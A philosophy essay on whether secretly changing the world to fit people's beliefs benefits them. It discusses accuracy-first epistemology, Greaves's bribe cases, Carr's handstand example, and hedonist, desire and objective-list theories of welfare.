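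He still can't learn from his thermometer what people usually learn from one. A reading of 12 on a working thermometer might mean that the boiler has failed or that someone has left a window open. On his, it means that the room is at 12 because the thermometer happened to show 12. He knows how warm the room is, but not how warm it would have been if nobody had interfered.

The case is stranger if the helper ignores the thermometer and makes the temperature whatever Temp believes it is, as the arranger does on the island. If Temp knows this, he has no evidence favoring 19 over 22 until he settles on one of them. Once he believes that it is 19, he can infer that the helper will make it 19, and perhaps he then knows that it is. But this is very close to setting a dial, and he might as well choose the temperature he would like.

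If Temp hired the helper and remembers doing so, he is simply well informed. If he has forgotten, like the people who enter the later version of Nozick's machine, he might argue that people often know things without remembering how they learned them, and that he is right because of a sensible arrangement he made. But someone who has forgotten where she learned the date of a battle did once learn it, whereas Temp never had any evidence about today's temperature and now relies on a broken thermometer. He deserves the kind of credit an archer would deserve for hiring the person with the wind machine, which is credit for finding a clever way to hit the target, not for skill at archery.

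The islanders can gain knowledge without hearing about the arranger. An islander who believed the boat came at noon before it was moved to noon, and who hasn't been to the quay since, is in Temp's position. After a week of watching the boat come in at noon, she knows when it comes, because her belief now rests on what the boat does. In the same way, an islander can use test strips to gain knowledge of the water in the bucket, but not of the well. The farmers can know that a newcomer has been late all month, but not what she is like as a worker.

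### Refusing credit and finding a loss

So someone who values knowledge can deny the arranger credit for making some beliefs true, though often only until the believer checks them. It is harder to say why the believer should care whether her belief is knowledge. Plato pointed out in the *Meno* that a person with a true belief about the road to Larissa will get there just as well as someone who knows the way. Similarly, an islander with a true belief about when it is noon will meet the boat even if that belief isn't knowledge.

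The reliability of its source doesn't explain why knowledge is better than mere true belief. Carter recounts the critics' argument that a good cup of espresso is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Temp's beliefs, moreover, come from about as reliable a source as anyone could want. Carter suggests instead that knowledge is an achievement, and that achievements are worth having for their own sake. We prefer an archer's skilful hit to a lucky one, though both arrows hit the target. Pritchard can't adopt this answer directly, because on his weaker condition some knowledge, like the traveller's, is not an achievement.

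Even if Carter is right, refusing the arranger credit doesn't show that the islander has lost anything. She had a false belief about when the boat came, and moving the boat made that belief true but not yet knowledge. So the arranger has deprived her of knowledge only if she would otherwise have gone to the quay and found out. That achievement might not have been worth much. Carter notes that trivial achievements may have little value all things considered, and finding out when a boat comes is fairly trivial.

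Someone who values only true belief has to give the arranger credit for making the brother's belief true. Once the arranger has put as many nests on the cliff as the brother believed were there, his belief is, on this view, worth as much as his sister's, though she climbed up and counted the nests. An objection to the arranger would have to rest on something else, such as other truths the brother would have learned if his sister had come home and told him he was wrong.

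## Whether accuracy counts when the world is adjusted

Some philosophers value only true belief, or something close to it. Accuracy-first epistemology is the view that the basic epistemic good is accuracy, or how close a person's degrees of belief are to the truth. Other virtues of a belief, such as fitting the evidence, matter because they help people be accurate. Many epistemologists have some sympathy with this way of thinking, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism*.

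Squared error is a common measure of inaccuracy. A credence of x has an error of (1 − x)² if the thing is true and x² if it is false, and a person's total error is the sum over everything she has a credence in. Suppose an islander has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it won't, although the two ought to add up to 1. Her total error will be 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would reduce those totals to 0.32 and 0.72, so they would be more accurate whether or not it rained. In 1998 the philosopher James M. Joyce proved that, on a range of measures, for any credences that break the laws of probability there are others that obey them and are more accurate whatever happens. Someone who cares only about accuracy therefore seems to have a good reason to obey those laws.

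Measured by squared error, changing the world to match a belief can improve accuracy as much as correcting the belief. An islander with a credence of 0.9 that the boat comes at noon has an error of 0.81 if it comes at three. If a friend tells her about the timetable and her credence drops to 0.1, her error falls to 0.01. Her error also falls to 0.01 if someone moves the boat to noon and leaves her credence at 0.9.

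An accuracy-first epistemologist can reply that the believer's other beliefs count too. Suppose she has a credence of 0.95 that nobody is secretly changing the timetable to suit the islanders. Secretly moving the boat makes this belief false and raises her error about it from 0.0025 to 0.9025. Across the two beliefs, she is less accurate than she was before anyone interfered. But this is an objection only to the secrecy, because she could be accurate about both if the arranger moved the boat and then told her.

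### A bribe from the summerhouse

Hilary Greaves (2013) described a case in which a person who wants to be accurate seems to have a reason to disbelieve her own eyes. Emily is walking in a garden, and a child is playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child on the grass is x, each of the ten has a 1 − x/2 chance of coming out in a minute.

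If Emily believes what she sees, her error about the child on the grass is 0. Each of the ten children in the summerhouse then has an even chance of coming out, so her best credence in each is 0.5. Her error is then 0.25 per child whether or not the child comes out, for a total of 2.5. If she is certain that there is no child on the grass, her error about that child is 1, the worst possible for a single credence. But all ten children will then come out, and she can be certain that they will, so her total error is 1.

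She can't do better by compromising. If her credences about the ten match their chances, her expected error is

(1 − x)² + 10 · (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x²

Her expected error rises all the way from x = 0 to x = 1. The bribe depends on the number of children in the summerhouse. With four, her expected error would be 1 whatever she believed, and with three she would do best to trust her eyes. The bribe also depends on how one measures accuracy, but Konek and Levinstein point out that someone could devise a similar case for any measure.

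In Greaves's example, Emily can see a child playing on the grass. If she becomes certain that no child is there, all the children in a nearby summerhouse will come out to play. Her belief about the grass would still be false, but the other children would become easy to predict, much as an ecosystem does when it is burned to ash. Greaves argued that any plausible accuracy-first theory would approve of Emily accepting the one false belief to gain the accurate ones, though hardly anyone thinks she should.

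### Adopting a belief and having it

Konek and Levinstein want to keep accuracy as the basic good and still say that Emily would be irrational to take the bribe. They judge the act of adopting a belief by its results and the state of having it only by its accuracy.

Write c for Emily's present credences, p for some credences she might have instead, and I(p, w) for the error of p if the world is w. Then

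expected error of adopting p = Σ c(w, if she adopted p) · I(p, w)

expected error of p as a state = Σ c(w) · I(p, w)

The formula for acts includes the effects a person's beliefs would have on the world, while the formula for states holds the world fixed and ranks credences (degrees of belief) by how well they fit it.

Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. Ten children are on their way out of the summerhouse, and the eleventh is still on the grass. Credences of 1 in all eleven would fit this world perfectly, while hers have an error of 1. Konek and Levinstein count a person as irrational if she ought to think some other set of credences more accurate than her own, so Emily is irrational by this standard. She couldn't get that accuracy by switching to the better set, because each of the ten children would then have only an even chance of coming out, and her expected error would be 5. If Emily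 instead trusts her eyes, she will have an error of 2.5, but no reason to think any other credences fit her world better.

Konek and Levinstein need an extra principle to reach their verdict against Emily. If she has a credence of 0 that there is a child on the grass, then by her own calculation her expected error is 0 and nothing is wrong. They say that when her credences conflict with chances she knows, she should calculate with the chances, and she knows there is a child because she can see one. They admit that the principle doesn't hold in general, since someone could invent imps who reward false beliefs about the chances themselves. So the verdict rests partly on her evidence, not only on how accurate she expects to be.

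The distinction does little to restrain the arranger. Konek and Levinstein agree that taking the bribe would be best if accuracy were all Emily wanted, but they think this is a practical judgement. Building a particle collider or reading your sister's diary might also make you more accurate, but leaving the diary alone isn't epistemically irrational. Moving a boat is the same kind of act, so epistemic rationality doesn't require it or rule it out. Once the boat comes at noon, Konek and Levinstein would have to rate the islander's belief as highly as God's belief in the light after it appeared.

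### The handstand

Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, argues that philosophers can't keep saying that rational belief aims at accuracy while ignoring a belief's effects. In her example, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells a student that only self-doubt can stop her doing a handstand, and that her chance of success will exactly equal her confidence. Before hearing this, the student had a credence of 0.5 that she would succeed, conditional on the teacher's claim being true. By Bayes' rule, her credence that she will succeed should now be 0.5.

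If her credence is y, she succeeds with a chance of y, and her expected error is

y(1 − y)² + (1 − y)y² = y(1 − y)

If a student's confidence that she will succeed is 0.5, her error is 0.25. If she is certain that she will succeed, or certain that she will fall, her belief comes true and her error is 0. A student who wanted only to be accurate would therefore make herself certain, and wouldn't care whether she was certain of succeeding or of falling.

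Carr thinks that a credence of 0.5 is perfectly reasonable here, and the formula for states gives the same result. From a starting credence of 0.5, it gives certainty of success an expected error of 0.5, because it includes the possibility that she is certain and falls over. But the student knows that if she were certain, she would succeed and her error would be 0. Carr concludes that the formula scores a set of numbers, partly in situations where nobody has those numbers as credences, and doesn't measure how accurate any belief of hers would be.

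Accuracy-first epistemologists usually defend their rules by saying that belief aims at the truth and that following the rules is a good way to get there. Carr argues that this defence supports only rules that take a belief's effects into account, and that those rules have very odd results. In a variant of her example, the student will succeed only if her credence in success is no higher than 0.5. She would then be most accurate with a credence of 0.5 in success and 0 in failure. These don't add up to 1, a mistake that Joyce's proof was supposed to rule out. The philosopher Michael Caie accepts that such credences can be rational. Carr would rather keep the rules that ignore effects and give up the idea that rationality consists in pursuing accuracy, though she admits that those rules then need some other justification.

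Konek and Levinstein reply that their rules are still a good means to accuracy, so long as the accuracy comes about in the right way. They compare two ways of giving your partner a present she wants. You could pay attention to her and work out what she would like, or you could buy her socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. The pill would probably produce a better match between the present and her desire, but it is a poor way of choosing presents.

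The pill is wrong partly because it involves drugging someone, which moving a boat doesn't. The analogy is still persuasive, and it would count against the arranger as well as the bribed Emily, because it adds a condition on how belief and world come to match. Squared error has no such condition, so anyone who accepts the analogy seems to value something besides accuracy.

### Valuing truth without producing more of it

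Perhaps the mistake is to assume that people should produce as much as they can of whatever is valuable. Gélineau (2025), in *The true, the good and the justified*, points out that friendship is valuable but doesn't require anyone to have as many friends as possible, and that politeness doesn't require anyone to hold a door open all day. Sylvan, in *An Epistemic Non-Consequentialism*, argues that we should first of all respect truth. He compares it to the value of persons, which gives us a duty to respect people but not to have more babies. On this view, promoting truth can still matter, but only in ways compatible with respecting it. Emily would hardly be respecting the truth about the child on the grass if she traded it for ten other truths.

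Gélineau also gives a more specific defence of the view that beliefs are justified when people form them in ways that tend to produce true beliefs. The philosopher Selim Berker objected that this view would justify absurd trades. His example is an atheist scientist who can win a research grant only by believing in God, and who would learn a great many truths with the money. Gélineau answers that the critics have borrowed an assumption from ethics, where some theories hold that people should maximise the total good. Under a theory of justification, each belief can be judged separately, by whether the person formed that belief in a way likely to produce a true one. The scientist's belief in God would fail this test whatever he later did with the grant, and so would Emily's denial of the child.

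This is a good answer to bribes, but it doesn't help with the handstand. The student has only one belief at stake, so she isn't trading it for anything. A policy of always being certain of success would also give her a true belief every time, so it would easily pass Gélineau's test, at least if the test is about how often a method gets things right. Temp's broken thermometer passes for the same reason. One could revise the test to ignore how a belief helps make itself true, but that would be a version of the rule Carr wanted someone to justify.

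Respect for truth doesn't obviously rule out moving the boat. Someone who repairs a bridge makes it true that the bridge is safe, and nobody thinks this disrespects the truth that it was dangerous. The arranger could defend moving the boat in the same way, but not purifying the well, because that keeps people believing something false.

It is also unclear how to decide between respecting truth and promoting it. Gélineau imagines a Guild of Right Angle Appreciators, whose members agree that right angles are valuable from the guild's point of view. Some want to make as many as possible, and others want to respect the existing ones. He thinks they can't settle the dispute by appealing to this value, because it is only a value within the guild. Similarly, anyone who says that truth is valuable "from the epistemic point of view" still has to say why it matters. Gélineau thinks different truths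 matter for different reasons, such as being useful to us or helping us to be good friends.

### Faith, intentions and promises

People often make their own beliefs true, and usually nobody minds. William James imagined a climber in the Alps who can save himself only by a dangerous leap, and who is more likely to succeed if he is confident. "Believe, and you shall be right, for you shall save yourself," James wrote in a passage quoted by Carr. James added that if the climber doubts, he will also be right, because he will die. So accuracy gives the climber no reason to prefer confidence to despair, and he should be confident because he wants to live.

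Intentions may work similarly. Carr mentions that, on some views, a person can't intend to do something unless she believes she will do it. If so, people make their own beliefs true whenever they do what they intended. A person who keeps a promise makes somebody else's belief true. Suppose an islander promises to meet her brother on the quay at noon, and he believes her. By noon it is pouring and she would rather stay at home, but she goes, partly because he expects her. She has changed the facts to fit his belief, and he would have been annoyed if she hadn't.

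The brother knows roughly how his belief will come true, because he is relying on his sister to keep her word, and she does. The islander expects the noon boat because of an old timetable, but the arranger is the one bringing it in. The sister also gives up her own afternoon, while the arranger makes a crew get up earlier and leaves the newcomers without steady work.

The arranger also makes the world match people's beliefs, not their wishes. If James's climber were sure he would fall, a friend would try to cheer him up, but an arranger would move the far ledge further away so that he did.

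Helpful confidence can also come with a mistaken belief. Suppose a climber gets across a gap because he is confident, but thinks he did it because his legs are strong. He was right that he would make it, but like the islanders he is wrong about why. He may therefore misjudge his chances at another gap where confidence makes no difference.

### Whether evidence can decide how confident to be

If a person's confidence affects the outcome, evidence about the outcome may not settle how confident they should be. Konek and Levinstein consider Bob, another of Greaves's characters, who is about to jump across a chasm. As with the handstand, his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. They conclude that any credence is rational for him. If his credence is 0.2, he knows that it is, so he knows that his chance is 0.2 and his credence fits the evidence. The same is true if it is 0.9,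 so the evidence gives him no reason to choose one credence over another.

Evidence can be more useful when holding a belief makes it less likely to be true. In a third case of Greaves's, Alice has an insecure boss who prefers employees without much confidence. If her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. A credence of 0.8 gives her a chance of only 0.2, and once she notices this, she can see that her credence is wrong. Only a credence of 0.5 matches the chance it produces.

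Carr thinks that evidence can support a particular credence in the handstand case too, and that it may support 0.5. What the teacher said favours neither success nor failure, so it seems natural for the student to favour neither. It would also be strange if her evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure, but nothing in between. Carr adds that the student might have good evidence about herself. For example, neuroscientists who had scanned her brain might tell her that she is the sort of person who is unsure in such situations, and it would be surprising if she had to ignore this evidence to be rational.

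The argument from evidence about oneself seems the strongest, and it could support other credences too. If the student has tried twenty handstands under the same conditions and managed eighteen, she has some reason to think she is usually about 0.9 confident, and so to expect a 0.9 chance this time. But this evidence bears on the handstand only by predicting how confident she will be. Someone who agrees with James could say that she shouldn't just predict her confidence when she might be able to improve it. Carr could answer that few people can make themselves confident at will, and that a student who usually wavers would be unwise to assume today will be different.

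If an islander knew that the arranger would bring the boat at whatever hour she expected, she would be in much the same position as Bob. She would be right whether she was sure of noon or of four, so neither her evidence nor a concern for accuracy would help her choose between them. She would have to think about when she wanted her post and whether the crew would mind.

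## What theories of welfare say is lost and gained

Even if all of an islander's beliefs were true, that wouldn't settle which hour for the boat would suit her best. That question is about her welfare, or how well her life goes for her. According to the Happier Lives Institute, philosophers tend to follow Derek Parfit in recognising three main kinds of theory of welfare: hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. People who hold different theories would disagree about whether the arranger has harmed the islanders. We can assume for now that the arranging makes nobody else worse off.

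### Pleasant experiences

Hedonists think welfare is a positive balance of pleasant over unpleasant experiences. They would approve of moving the boat, because nobody now wastes an afternoon on an empty quay, and of purifying the water, because nobody is ill. But they would not count making someone's belief true as a benefit in itself. If an islander thinks there are 40 nests on a cliff she will never visit, bringing in six more pairs of gulls makes her belief true without affecting anything she will ever feel.

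Hedonists also can't object to deception in itself. *The Elements of Well-Being* points out that a person can feel satisfied with her life while deluded about nearly everything except whether she feels satisfied. A hedonist would think it as good to put the village clocks back as to move the boat, if nobody ever noticed and the islanders' days went just as pleasantly.

A hedonist can still count some losses. The arranger prevents pleasant surprises as well as disappointments, so an islander who expects no visitors on her birthday gets none. She is better off overall only if she expects better than she would otherwise have got. The arrangement therefore benefits cheerful islanders and harms gloomy ones, who get the rain they dread on their picnics.

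### Getting what one wants

Desire theorists think a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, whether or not she finds out. Hawkins (2015), in *Well-Being*, describes four situations. A person may have what she wants and know it, lack it and know it, lack it without knowing, or have it without knowing. Hawkins uses these to separate the idea that it matters what really happens from the idea that it matters whether we know what happens. People often confuse the two when they discuss Nozick's experience machine.

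Suppose an islander wants a noon boat and wrongly believes there is one. If someone tells her the real timetable, she will correct her belief but still have no noon boat. If the arranger moves the boat to noon, she will have what she wants and her belief will be true. Someone who valued only true belief would find the two remedies equally good, but a desire theorist would usually prefer moving the boat.

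Now suppose she wants a noon boat and there is one, but she wrongly believes it comes at three. Telling her the truth lets her enjoy the boat she already has, while changing the world to match her belief means taking it away. Both remedies again make her right, but this time a desire theorist would think changing the world makes her life worse.

People also want to know things, and the arranger can frustrate that desire even while making their beliefs true. The woman who counted gull nests wanted to know how many there were, but the arranger had made the number match her guess. Hawkins suggests that part of caring about something is wanting to know about it. If so, a desire theorist can say that nearly everyone wants the truth about whatever matters most to them, even if they have never thought about whether they do. An islander who cares about her family's health would then lose more from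 a secret about the well than from one about the boat.

### A sick child

The best case for changing the world to match a belief is probably a parent who wrongly believes that a sick child is healthy. Suppose the child has no symptoms yet, and a doctor can either tell the parent or cure the child, but not both. The doctor should obviously cure the child, which makes the parent's belief true. Anyone who thinks we should always change the belief instead would have to leave the child ill. Doctors would normally tell the parent, but mainly so that the child gets treated.

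The doctor is right to cure the child because the child's health matters, and the parent's belief that the child is well has very little to do with it. The doctor should do the same if the parent has no opinion. The doctor should also cure the child if the parent correctly believes the child is ill, even though this would make a true belief false until the parent heard the news. Making the parent's original belief true is only a by-product of the cure. If a parent wrongly believes that a healthy child is ill, a doctor who cared about making the belief true would have to infect the child.

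Philosophers disagree about whether health is valuable in itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* uses it as an example of something we value both for its own sake and for what it lets us do. Hawkins thinks it is only a means, though an extremely useful one, and doubts that a disease makes someone's life worse if she dies in an accident before it has any effect. On Hawkins's view, curing a child of such a disease does nothing for the child. The only remaining reason for the cure is that it makes the parent right, which would be a very odd reason to give a child medicine.

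So this defence works for changes that would be worth making whatever the believer thought, but it doesn't support secrecy. A doctor who later gets the chance should tell the parent about the disease, especially if it might come back.

### Happiness that would survive the news

Hedonism seems to misjudge the welfare of people who are happy only because they are deceived. Petersen recounts the well-known case of a businessman who believes, at the end of his life, that his family loves him, his community respects him and his business has succeeded. He is wrong about all three, and his wife has cheated on him. The philosopher L. W. Sumner deals with such cases by requiring happiness to be informed. Hawkins explains that a person's happiness meets this requirement if learning the facts would not undermine it, even if she doesn't know them.

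An islander would probably not mind learning who had moved the mail boat, so her contentment passes Sumner's test. She might be horrified to learn about the buckets. It is harder to predict how the artist would react to learning that the arranger had won over his critics. He might be delighted that they now admire his work, or he might feel that the way their admiration came about had spoiled it.

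On Sumner's theory, two people could live through the same arranged week and only one of them be worse off. This seems reasonable if the arrangement concerns only a boat. It seems less reasonable if somebody has arranged a man's entire life, because Sumner would have to say the man had lost nothing if he was easygoing enough not to mind finding out.

Hawkins finds it plausible that having an accurate picture of one's own life is good in itself, but thinks true belief is enough and knowledge adds nothing. She imagines Julia, who is right about all the important facts of her life, including that her husband loves her, but entirely by luck. Hawkins can't see that Julia's life is any worse for that.

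This may help the case for the arranger, who is a more dependable source of true beliefs than luck. But Julia is right about *everything* important, which for Hawkins includes how a person's projects have turned out and why. An islander who thinks her shop does well because she is shrewd, when it does well because the arranger sends customers, is wrong about why her project succeeded.

Hawkins thinks a person's welfare requires a fairly rich and accurate picture, and that further truths make no difference to it. So an islander loses almost nothing if a hidden arranger is behind the mail boat, but a great deal if one is behind her marriage, her work and her friendships. Hawkins also thinks that small flattering illusions are often harmless, partly because they respond to evidence. A man who thinks he is funnier than he is will lower his opinion of himself if it is clear that nobody else finds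 him funny, but this can only happen if people sometimes don't laugh at his jokes.

### Truths and explanations

Objective-list theorists think that some things make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Hurka (2024) defends knowledge and achievement as goods of this kind. He thinks that a true belief has some value, and so does a belief based on good evidence. In his view, a belief that is both has more value if the facts that make it true also explain why the person has her evidence. In a case like Temp's, he thinks, the evidence explains the fact, when the fact should explain the evidence.

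Hurka shows how a connection can add value by imagining two things worth 5 units each on their own and 15 together when connected. Suppose truth and good evidence have those values, though Hurka suspects that evidence is worth more. An islander who trusted a usually reliable old timetable had 5, for her evidence, while the boat came at three. She has 10 once the arranger changes the boat's time to match her belief. She would have had 15 if a friend had shown her the new timetable instead, but she also reaches 15 by watching the boat come in for a week. So she is better off than when she was mistaken, and the remaining loss is temporary for anything she can check. Hurka leaves open whether the connection adds a lot or a little.

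Carter suggested that knowledge is valuable because it is an achievement. Hurka disagrees, partly because the value of knowledge doesn't vary with how great an achievement it is. It is easy to read about a law of physics, and very hard to find out how many blades of grass a lawn had a hundred years ago, but the law is much more worth knowing.

In a second lecture, Hurka (2024) says some truths are worth more than others partly because they explain more. In his simplest model, each thing a person knows is worth 1 unit, plus 1 for every other thing she uses it to explain, directly or indirectly. Seven unconnected facts are worth 7. If one of them explains the other six, the total is 13. If one explains two others, and each of those explains two more, the total is 17.

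Suppose an islander knows four everyday facts about when things arrive. She explains them in pairs by two further beliefs, about the shipping company and the post office, and explains all six by a general belief that the mainland runs efficiently. By Hurka's rules, knowing all this would be worth 17. But if the arranger is secretly responsible for every arrival, her three explanations are false, even if her evidence supports them well. Hurka suggests counting a well-supported false belief at half value, which gives her 10: 4 for the everyday facts, 1.5 for each of the two middle explanations and 3 for the general one. He attaches no importance to the exact numbers, but in this example she keeps the full value of knowing the facts and loses much of the value of explaining them.

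If the arranger confessed to her, she could get back to 17. Her two middle beliefs would then be about a call to the shipping company and a letter to the post office, and her general belief would be that somebody makes things arrive when she expects them.

Some philosophers think that understanding is different from knowledge and more valuable. Jonathan Kvanvig argued for this in a 2003 book that DePaul and Grimm call pioneering (*Review Essay on Jonathan Kvanvig's The Value of Knowledge*, 2007). He holds that understanding something means grasping how the facts about it fit together, and that a person can do this even if she got the facts right by luck. For example, she might have happened to pick the only accurate book out of eight on a library shelf.

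This could help the thorough arranger who made the boat wait for the post office's sorting. Kvanvig could allow that an islander who already believed the boat waited for the sorting now understands its timing, up to a point. Pritchard is stricter because he treats understanding as an achievement, so she must be right about the connection through her own ability, but she is right because the arranger stepped in. If the sorting had nothing to do with the boat, neither of them would say that she understood its timing.

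Kelp and Simion (2017), in *Commodious Knowledge*, accept that some knowledge is useless, such as knowing how many grains of sand are in a jar. They argue that knowledge in general still has special value, because it is our usual way of representing the world correctly, while true belief without knowledge is rare. On a thoroughly arranged island, such belief would be common, so knowledge would lose some of this advantage.

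Kelp and Simion also argue, more tentatively, that a flourishing life needs plenty of knowledge, because a person who keeps failing to learn what she easily could and should learn hasn't realised her potential. An islander can't easily learn about her own well while the arranger is at work, so she is excused for not learning about it, but being excused doesn't develop her mind.

### Success and who brings it about

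In *Featured Philosop-her*, Bradford (2016) gives running a marathon, baking a perfect soufflé and cultivating a bonsai tree as examples of achievements. According to a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks an achievement is something a person competently brings about despite difficulty, and that a task is difficult because of the effort it takes.

Suppose a baker believes her soufflé will rise. It wouldn't on its own, but the arranger adjusts the oven while she isn't looking. She gets her soufflé and her belief comes true, but its rising isn't her achievement. If the arranger stands ready to adjust the oven but never needs to, the success is still her own. So a guarantee of success doesn't by itself take anything away from her.

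The arranger doesn't always make things easier. If an islander expects to finish her boathouse only after a miserable winter's work, she will have to do that work. If she builds it competently, Bradford can count it as a considerable achievement. Hurka points out that games work in a similar way, because their rules forbid the easy route, such as carrying a golf ball to the hole. Unlike golfers, though, the islander didn't choose the difficulty.

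Bradford and Hurka disagree about whether achievement requires effort. Bradford describes a virtuoso violinist who effortlessly plays a piece that hardly anyone else can play. She holds that the performance isn't an achievement for him, although his years of training may have been. Hurka thinks the performance is plainly an achievement, because it is complex and precise. Their views also differ about an islander who wrongly believes that she could easily play a very difficult tune, and whose arranger sends her a teacher good enough that she eventually can. On Bradford's view she achieves something while she practises but nothing once the tune is easy, whereas on Hurka's she achieves something every time she plays it. On either view, the arranger has made her belief true by improving her abilities, which is much better for her than adjusting the oven.

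Perfectionists would welcome the teacher too. They think a good life consists of developing and using characteristically human capacities, and *Agents and Achievement* explains that Bradford values achievements because they use the will and reason so well. Perfectionists would object to most other fittings because the islander gets no practice in noticing and correcting her mistakes. This objection is serious if the arranger makes all her beliefs true, but trivial if the arranger does so only for her belief about the boat. Von Kriegstein (2024) argues that one version of perfectionism cannot explain the value of either achievement or knowledge, which casts some doubt on whether any version can. But a perfectionist could still object that the islander's capacities go unused.

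Hurka also thinks that part of a good life is making it oneself, according to Metapsychology's review of his book *The Best Things in Life*. Secretly fitting the world to a person's beliefs interferes with this. An islander may assume that she will never live anywhere else because she has never thought of leaving as possible, not because she wants to stay. If the arranger makes sure that no job on the mainland ever comes up, her assumption settles where she will live without her ever making a decision.

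### Whether the search is worth more than the answer

In 1778 the German writer Gotthold Ephraim Lessing imagined God offering him either all truth or only the drive to search for it, on the condition that if he chose the drive he would always be wrong. Lessing wrote that he would choose the drive, because pure truth was for God alone. If he was right that the drive is more valuable, a person loses something better than truth when someone keeps changing the world to make their beliefs true.

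But suppose doctors wrongly believe that lemon juice cures a fatal fever, and the arranger can alter the germ so that it does. If the arranger does this, the researchers who would have discovered the real cure lose a great achievement, and the patients live. It would be monstrous to let the patients die for the researchers' sake.

The reply doesn't show that searching has no value of its own. Hurka thinks successful research can be valuable because it produces knowledge, may express a love of knowledge, and can be a difficult achievement. Games show that a difficult achievement can be valuable even when its goal is unimportant. If a woman gets a crossword clue wrong and the arranger reprints the puzzle so that her answer fits, she loses the achievement of solving it, which was the crossword's only purpose. In the fever case, much more than the search is at stake. Lessing's bargain is unattractive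 even for a crossword, because few people would do one if they were bound to get every answer wrong.

Surprise seems to be good only as a means. A dirty test strip is useful because of what it reveals, and a surprise party is good because it is fun. The same seems true of correcting mistakes. Recovering from an illness is good, but no one would fall ill in order to recover, and it would be just as strange to acquire a false belief in order to correct it.

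Missing the chance to learn is more plausibly a loss of welfare. Learning something difficult is an achievement, and Hawkins notes that Richard Kraut thinks enjoying the acquisition of knowledge is good in itself. But an islander who never had to learn a boat's timetable has missed little achievement or enjoyment.

### Asking for it

An islander might ask the arranger to make the world match her beliefs. If she remembers asking, she has chosen the arrangement and can understand why things happen as she expects. But like Temp with his helper, she might as well ask for what she wants, unless she likes being right or has already made plans based on her beliefs.

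If she asks for the changes and then forgets that she did, she has consented, but her explanations are false again and her passing assumptions start to affect her life. Her happiness might pass Sumner's test, since she may well not mind when she learns what she agreed to. Whether she still has what she wants is less certain, because she may have changed her mind.

The table gives the main losses and gains for a believer, compared with leaving her beliefs and the facts alone.

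| Theory or good | What she may lose | What she may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasant surprises and the fun of finding out | Fewer disappointments, if she expects good things |
| Desire satisfaction | Things she wanted but didn't expect | Things she both wanted and expected |
| Informed happiness | Happiness that wouldn't survive learning about the arranger | Happiness that would |
| True belief | Being right about why things happen, if the arranging is secret | Being right about the matched facts |
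| Knowledge | Facts she would have discovered by being wrong | Knowledge of the matched facts, once she checks them |
| Understanding | True explanations, if the arranging is secret | New explanations, if she learns how the arranger works |
| Achievement | Successes that the arranger brings about for her | Successes of her own, if the arranger improves her skills |
| Autonomy | Decisions that her unexamined expectations now make for her | More control, if she asked for the arrangement and remembers |
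| Perfectionism | Practice in noticing and correcting mistakes | Practice in any skills the arranger helps her develop |

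## Weighing many true beliefs against harm to one person

The table covers only the believer. But if being right is good for people, changing one fact to match a widely held belief can benefit many of them at once, which might seem to justify harming someone else.

Joan of Arc died at the stake in 1431. Suppose instead that she escaped, her friends faked the evidence of her death, and she lived out her life in peace. Most of us would be delighted to hear it. But then the millions of people who learned at school that she burned would be wrong. A hedonist's online essay presents this as the Joan of Arc challenge to objective-list theory. If knowledge is good in itself, as objective-list theorists usually hold, the escape left all those people worse off, and if there are enough of them, it seems better that she burned.

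### Adding up the believers

Let N be the number of believers, v the value each of them gains if the belief is true, and h the harm to the person it is about. If we add up benefits and harms across people, the theory favours the harm when

N × v > h

Suppose one unit is the value of a pleasant hour. Joan was about nineteen, so another forty years would have given her some 230,000 waking hours. Adding a great deal for her agony, we can set the harm, h, at a million. If the value to each believer of being right about her death, v, is only 0.01, or 36 pleasant seconds, the total gain equals the harm at 100 million believers. With 300 million, the gain is three times the harm. If v is a hundred times smaller, it takes 10 billion believers to equal the harm, a number that could still be reached if people kept teaching history for long enough.

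In a milder case from the essay, a man chooses whether to go hungry for ten hours. Future historians will have good evidence that he went hungry either way, so they will be right if he does and wrong if he eats. If the hunger harms him by 10 units, the true beliefs of a thousand historians would be enough to balance it. The essay's author thinks the man has no reason at all to go hungry for the historians' sake, though he would have a good reason if it benefited hundreds of millions of people in some ordinary way.

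Other goods on the list raise similar trade-offs. Suppose billions of engineers have devoted their lives to building rooms that nobody can enter without a code. A man learns that he will soon be able to walk through walls. Unless he cuts off his legs, this ability will make their rooms a failure, even if he never uses it. In another case, Robin, an alien with a billion friends, has to choose between dying now and dying after an hour of torture. His friends are happily thinking how lucky they are to have him. If such happiness is worth more while the friend is still alive, Robin should apparently choose the torture.

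All these cases depend on adding up small benefits to different people, which objective-list theory doesn't require. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, defines it as a theory about what is good or bad for a person. It can be combined with the view that we should compare people's losses one at a time. On this view, Joan's escape is better however many believers there are, because she loses a million units by burning and no believer loses more than 0.01 by her escape. But small benefits sometimes do seem to add up. Most people would let one man miss his lunch to save a hundred million others a minute's headache.

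Hedonists who add up pleasures also have trouble with large numbers, because they must favour burning Joan if a big enough crowd would enjoy watching. But they never have to favour it for the sake of people who couldn't tell the difference, which is the advantage the essay claims for hedonism.

### Making the gain smaller

Someone who does add up benefits can say that only knowledge of important matters counts, which is how *The Elements of Well-Being* words the entry on the list. This answers the case of the hungry man, whose missed meals are unimportant to historians, but not the case of Joan. The essay argues that if any knowledge is valuable, it must include what a historian learns in a career spent studying her, and what makes an attentive pupil well educated.

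That seems right, but the essay probably exaggerates what people would lose. If Joan had secretly escaped, people would be wrong only about the end of her story. They would still be right that she led an army and stood trial. They would also be right about much of what happened afterwards, because news of her burning would have affected her followers in the same way whether or not it was true.

Perhaps each new fact is worth less to people who already know a lot. Pummer (2017), in *Lopsided Lives*, considers a limit on how much goods other than pleasure can add to one life, which he sets at 1,000 for illustration. Five units of these goods add 300, 200 units add 999, and 20 million units add 999.999. A learned historian is so close to the limit that another truth about Joan adds almost nothing to the historian's life. A child with 5 units gains an average of about 3.6 from each further unit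 up to 200.

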